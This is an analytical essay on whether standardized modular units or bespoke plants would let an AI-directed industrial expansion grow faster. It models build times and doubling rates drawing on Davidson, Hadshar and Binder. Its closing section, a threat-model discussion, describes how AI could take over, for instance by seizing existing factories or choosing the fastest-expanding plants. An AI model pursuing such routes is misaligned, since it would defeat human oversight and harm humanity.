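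Shan and colleagues attribute much of Jalapeño's performance to designing the hardware and software together. For instance, each group of cores has fast access to its own part of the memory, which works well only if the software puts the right data there. OpenAI arranged this without changing the memory chips.

Plant designers could use AI in a similar way. They could keep the expensive modules standard and tailor the pipes, cables and controls between them, or offer the modules in a few sizes. With two 50-unit modules and one 30-unit module, the plant in the example would have exactly the capacity it needs and cost $139 million, including connections, only $6 million more than the bespoke plant with free design. The manufacturer would have to design and test the additional size and make tools for it, but could share those costs among all the sites that need it.

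## How does the choice affect the speed of an AI-directed industrial expansion?

An industrial expansion uses its own output to grow, so its speed depends on how much each plant produces and how soon it starts producing. Cheap design can help with both. But in a fast-growing economy, each month spent on construction sacrifices much more growth than it does today, which favors designs that builders can finish quickly.

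### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar divide the expansion into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Finally, very small machines do the building, a stage Davidson and Hadshar call nanotechnology.

The first stage brings a one-time jump in output. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Office workers displaced by AI could also double the manual workforce. These gains multiply to a factor of 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. The estimate seems to assume that existing machines could keep up with the extra labor. Better organization would probably help most on badly run construction sites, so bespoke plants might benefit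 a lot at this stage.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots and other machines would take to double in number. They compare the value that American manufacturers add in a year ($2.6 billion) with the value of the manufacturers' buildings and equipment ($5.4 billion). They must mean trillions, since official data on FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* page show manufacturing output of $2.67 trillion in 2022, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* lists $5.46 trillion of fixed assets. The error does not affect the result, which depends only on the ratio. Manufacturers take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth.

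Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. It is too short because human labor accounts for roughly half of production costs, but automated factories could run day and night, which they think more than offsets this. Better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a further factor of two to four. They settle on about a year or less, although they write "a few years" elsewhere in the same research note.

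A second method starts from how quickly a robot pays for itself. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, and they now take one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect very large cost penalties for building that fast. They think the penalties would be small if the number of robots doubled every two years, and they lower their estimate to about a year to account for cheaper AI labor.

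Neither method provides much evidence about the choice between standardized units and bespoke plants. The precedents cited for fast growth are more suggestive. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, and manufacturers make all three in long runs from fixed designs.

### Growth from copying alone

A ratio for manufacturing leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them by using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all human work, including physical work through robots.

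His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the calculation. Besides purchases, it uses data on the buildings and equipment each industry needs and how fast they wear out. If consumers receive nothing and all output goes into further growth, then

x = Ax + Dx + rBx

where x lists the output of every industry. Ax is the materials that production uses up, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and Bx is the capital needed to produce x. The growth rate r is the fastest at which every industry can expand together.

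Binder finds that an AI-directed industrial economy could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because extra factories would have no workers, people consume about four-fifths of output, and most investment replaces worn-out capital.

The calculation keeps production methods as they were in 2017, so all the growth comes from making more of what industry already knows how to make. An industrial explosion therefore does not require cheap design, provided that AI can run the factories and robots. Cheap design could make one faster by getting more output from each dollar of capital or by shortening construction.

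Construction matters a great deal in this economy. It makes up 19.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix of industries, compared with 4.7% today.

### The effect of build time

A simple model isolates the effect of build time. Suppose an industry reinvests everything it produces, and would grow at a rate g if new plants could open immediately. If plants take L years to build, the capital that opens today came from the output of L years ago, when the industry was smaller. The growth rate r then satisfies

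r = g × exp(−r × L)

where exp is the exponential function. Binder uses the same equation to explain construction delays.

If g is 0.693 a year, capacity would double every year without delays. A two-year construction time lowers the growth rate, r, to 0.347, half of g. The industry doubles while each plant is being built, so the plant increases the industry's capacity by half the percentage it would have if it had opened immediately.

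The equation assumes that builders spend all the money on the first day. If they spread it evenly over construction, the growth rate is r = ln(1 + gL) / L, and the delay slows growth less.

| Build time | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Doubling time with even spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 years | 390-fold | 1.1 years |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 85-fold | 1.3 years |
| 2 years | 2.0 years | 32-fold | 1.6 years |
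| 7 years | 3.7 years | 6.5-fold | 2.7 years |

Binder's full model is less sensitive to slow construction, because structures make up only about half of its capital. Lengthening their construction time from six months to four years raises the doubling time from about 12 months to 17.

The model also gives how much more productive a bespoke plant must be to justify a longer build. In an economy growing at rate r, a plant that takes t years longer to build has to produce exp(r × t) times as much per dollar. Suppose copies take three months to build and the economy doubles about every 1.2 years. A bespoke plant that takes a year to build then has to be 1.6 times as productive as a copy, one that takes two years 2.8 times, and one that takes seven years 56 times. If the economy grew at 3% a year, the seven-year plant would only have to be 1.2 times as productive.

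Economies of scale are also worth less when the economy grows quickly. Under the 0.6 rule, a plant with ten times the capacity costs 60% less per unit of capacity. That saving justifies waiting about 18 more years at an interest rate of 5%, but only about 18 more months in an economy that doubles every 1.2 years.

Bespoke plants slow an expansion when they take longer to build, but slow construction is more common among large plants than among bespoke plants in general. A reactor copied from an existing design can still take years to build, while a custom layout for a solar farm may not delay construction at all.

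More planning before construction can also make construction faster. In an extreme example from Vernon's *How to Build a House in One Day* (2023), competing builders put up an ordinary house in under three hours, after a team representing all the trades had spent months on the design and construction plan. Builders normally avoid so much planning, which Vernon thinks lengthens construction. He also expects robots to shorten it, because they can work nearly around the clock and switch from carpentry to plumbing without waiting for another crew. He thinks faster construction could bring back megaprojects by reducing interest, which can make up half the upfront cost of a nuclear plant that takes more than ten years to build.

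### Why design time matters less than construction time

Design takes time too, but it ties up much less capital than construction. During design, the owner has paid for little besides the engineers' work. By the middle of construction, the owner has also paid for steel, concrete and machinery that produce nothing yet.

Suppose a plant takes a year to design and two years to build, and design makes up 10% of its cost. If g is the same as before and the design is paid for at the start of the design year, capacity doubles every 2.05 years. Without the design year, but at the same total cost, it would double every 2.00 years.

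| Change to the plant | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 years |
| Design takes no time but costs the same | 2.00 years |
| Design takes no time and is free | 1.88 years |
| Construction takes one year instead of two | 1.62 years |

Most of the gain from free, instant design comes from the lower cost of the plant. Cutting a year from construction helps more than twice as much as removing the design stage.

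Slow design delays the first plants. After that, if engineers know early enough what the industry will need and where, they can design the next round of plants while crews build the current one. This is harder with bespoke plants because engineers need to know the site and its ground conditions first. Cheap design would be more valuable if needs changed so quickly that nobody could plan a year ahead.

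### When one sector is slow

An expanding industry would use both standardized units and bespoke plants. If the two can replace each other, investors can choose whichever grows faster. But if factories need something that only slow plants provide, those plants limit how fast the rest can grow.

Let s be the share of capital in slow plants, which take L₂ years to build, while the rest takes L₁. If the industry needs both in fixed proportions,

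g = r × [(1 − s) × exp(r × L₁) + s × exp(r × L₂)]

The table uses a build time of three months for the fast plants and the same g as before.

| Share of capital in slow plants | Doubling time if they take 2 years | Doubling time if they take 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 3.0 years |
| All | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |

If only a tenth of the capital takes seven years to build, the whole industry doubles slightly more slowly than if every plant took two years. Replacing the seven-year plants with three-month units that did the same job would speed up growth, even if the units cost nine times as much.

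Electricity is likely to be one of the slower sectors to expand. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's economy to the fastest-growing one, with consumption held at its current level. In this model, machinery and metal production double in months, because the current economy makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities take much longer, because they are already a large part of the economy and new capacity requires a lot of capital.

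If equipment runs day and night and there are no construction delays, utilities could double their output in 2.4 years. With an average delay of half a year, the first doubling takes 4.1 years, and with a one-year delay it takes 5.6. A second doubling takes about two more years, because by then the economy produces far more of the equipment that growth needs. A power station that took seven years to build would open too late to contribute to the first doubling.

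Before accounting for construction delays, Binder estimates that an economy powered entirely by nuclear plants could double in about 1.4 years, compared with 1.5 years for one that uses solar panels and batteries. Nuclear would probably lose this lead if reactors took several years to build and solar farms took one, but it might keep the lead if builders could copy reactors in months.

### Redesigning production for machines

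Cheap design could speed growth most by redesigning production methods that engineers developed for human workers. Factories have offices, parking lots and locker rooms, and excavators have cabs for drivers. Owners also chose machines that save labor, a choice that would be wasteful if robot labor cost less than a tenth as much as human labor.

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster the economy could grow with methods that exist now or existed in the past. Binder considers four changes:

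- Owners stop paying for buildings and services that only people need.
- Average plants close part of the gap with the best ones in their industry.
- Engineers choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.
- Factories use more robot labor and less specialized machinery.

With construction delays included and none of these changes made, the economy doubles in about 12 months. The first change, in which Binder has the most confidence, shortens the doubling time to about nine and a half months, and all four together shorten it to about six.

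Some of the most useful methods may be old ones. Binder compares a steel mill from 1947 that employed fifty workers with one from 2017 that employs five but needs far more machinery for each ton of steel. The older mill is the better choice when labor is nearly free. For 97 industries, Binder used the model to select the cheapest method from those of five different years between 1947 and 2017. Combined with the first three changes, this lowered the doubling time to between four and a half and five months. With all the improvements, his central range for the doubling time is four to eight months.

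The argument for cheaper, less durable equipment applies directly to large plants. A power station or dam that lasts for decades is attractive when interest rates are low. At 5% interest, about 72% of the present value of a 30-year plant's output comes after its fifth year. In an economy that doubles every 1.2 years, with rates of return equally high, that share falls to about 5%. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, also covers why a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure.

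These changes would require an enormous amount of design labor because engineers would have to rework thousands of products and processes. But they could do most of the work once for each type of factory and then copy the design. The need for so much redesign is therefore a better reason to use cheap design labor on standardized units than on bespoke plants.

Redesign would also speed up growth more if plants could be built quickly. Suppose it doubled g, so that capacity would double every six months if construction took no time. With three-month construction, the doubling time would fall from 1.2 years to less than eight months. With seven-year construction, it would fall only from 3.7 years to 2.8.

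Binder's estimates depend on uncertain engineering judgments. For example, the limits on how much engineers could reduce the cost of each kind of equipment came from Anthropic's Claude and weren't based on measurements. He also compares growth rates before and after the changes without modeling how long the redesign would take.

### Are smaller things faster to build?

Davidson and Hadshar expect machines to shrink as the expansion continues, because smaller objects are faster to build. They point out that bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms, and that a small object has more surface area for its volume, so it can take in material faster relative to its mass. On this basis they think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks.

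An engineer who commented on the third part of Binder's series roughly calculated a doubling time of about five weeks for ordinary machines made five times smaller. He assumed that most industrial processes would run five times as fast at that scale, but listed exceptions including ovens and electric motors. A miniature economy would also need to make full-sized goods at some point, but he thought this would take only a small part of its capacity.

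Organisms are weak evidence about factories because a bacterium does not have to make the turbines and chip plants that an industrial economy needs. The claim is also about size rather than standardization, though in practice the two would go together, because an industry of tiny machines would need vast numbers of them and could hardly design each one separately.

### What could slow the expansion

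People may not want so much output, but Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's production, or over three doublings. People would also want to consume some of the output during the expansion. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months. Consumers who could afford custom-built houses might create demand for tailored design, even if the factories supplying the materials were all copies of a standard design.

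Regulation could be a stronger limit, and it would affect bespoke plants more, because standardized units can share a single design approval. If the number of plants doubles every year, regulators will have about a thousand times as many bespoke designs to review after ten years. Human reviewers could not keep up unless they let AI do much of the checking.

Binder doubts that regulation would stop the expansion, because permissive states and countries would gain so much from it. The expansion might need only a small start. In a simple model in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investing 0.1% of GDP a year in a fully automated sector doubles total output in about twelve years, and investing 13% doubles it in about five. But the model assumes that the automated sector can grow at full speed wherever it is allowed. His estimates for redesigned production make the stronger assumption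 that there are no regulatory delays at all.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, since everyone else could move to the remaining task. This argument holds for jobs most people can learn, but it is weaker if the remaining task is approving the design of a chemical plant, which takes years of training. An expansion that built bespoke plants would run short of these experts sooner than one that built copies of a standard design.

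Automation could also arrive gradually. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which both production and research become automated over time, and they calibrate it with evidence on past American automation. If automation were gradual, human labor would constrain the expansion for longer, whichever kind of plant investors chose.

Building faster also costs more, but rapid growth justifies paying a higher premium. In an economy that doubles every 1.2 years, an owner could pay up to 82% more for a plant that opened a year sooner. At 5% interest, the limit would be about 5%. The third part of Binder's series lists some delays that money cannot remove because physics imposes them, such as the time concrete takes to harden. An advanced chip now takes about 90 days to produce. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which suggests that six months is realistic for some large factories,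 but does not show that a refinery or a reactor could be ready as quickly.

Other researchers are more cautious about overall growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find that most are unlikely to be decisive. They consider explosive growth plausible, but do not conclude that anyone should be highly confident of it. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, expects AI to speed up science and technology greatly but forecasts growth orders of magnitude lower. If that forecast is right, build time would matter much less, and large bespoke plants would keep more of their appeal.

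### Doubling time and AI takeover

Davidson and Hadshar argue that, other things equal, a faster industrial explosion would allow AI to overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. The choice between standardized units and slower-to-build bespoke plants could therefore affect how much time people have to notice a problem and respond. An automated sector that starts with a thousandth of today's industrial capacity needs ten doublings to match it. At constant growth rates and without outside investment, that takes about 12 years if construction takes three months, 20 years if it takes two years, and 37 years if it takes seven years.

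A takeover could take less time than these periods. An AI system might need far less capacity than today's industry has, or might gain control of existing factories. It could also choose the plants that expand capacity fastest, even if most owners preferred bespoke ones.

The doubling time would also affect competition between countries. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. The same lead would mean twice the production if capacity doubled every two years, and about 1.5 times if it doubled every 3.7 years. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his Forethought colleague Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A country that relied on slow plants would find that harder, and its rivals would have more time to catch up.
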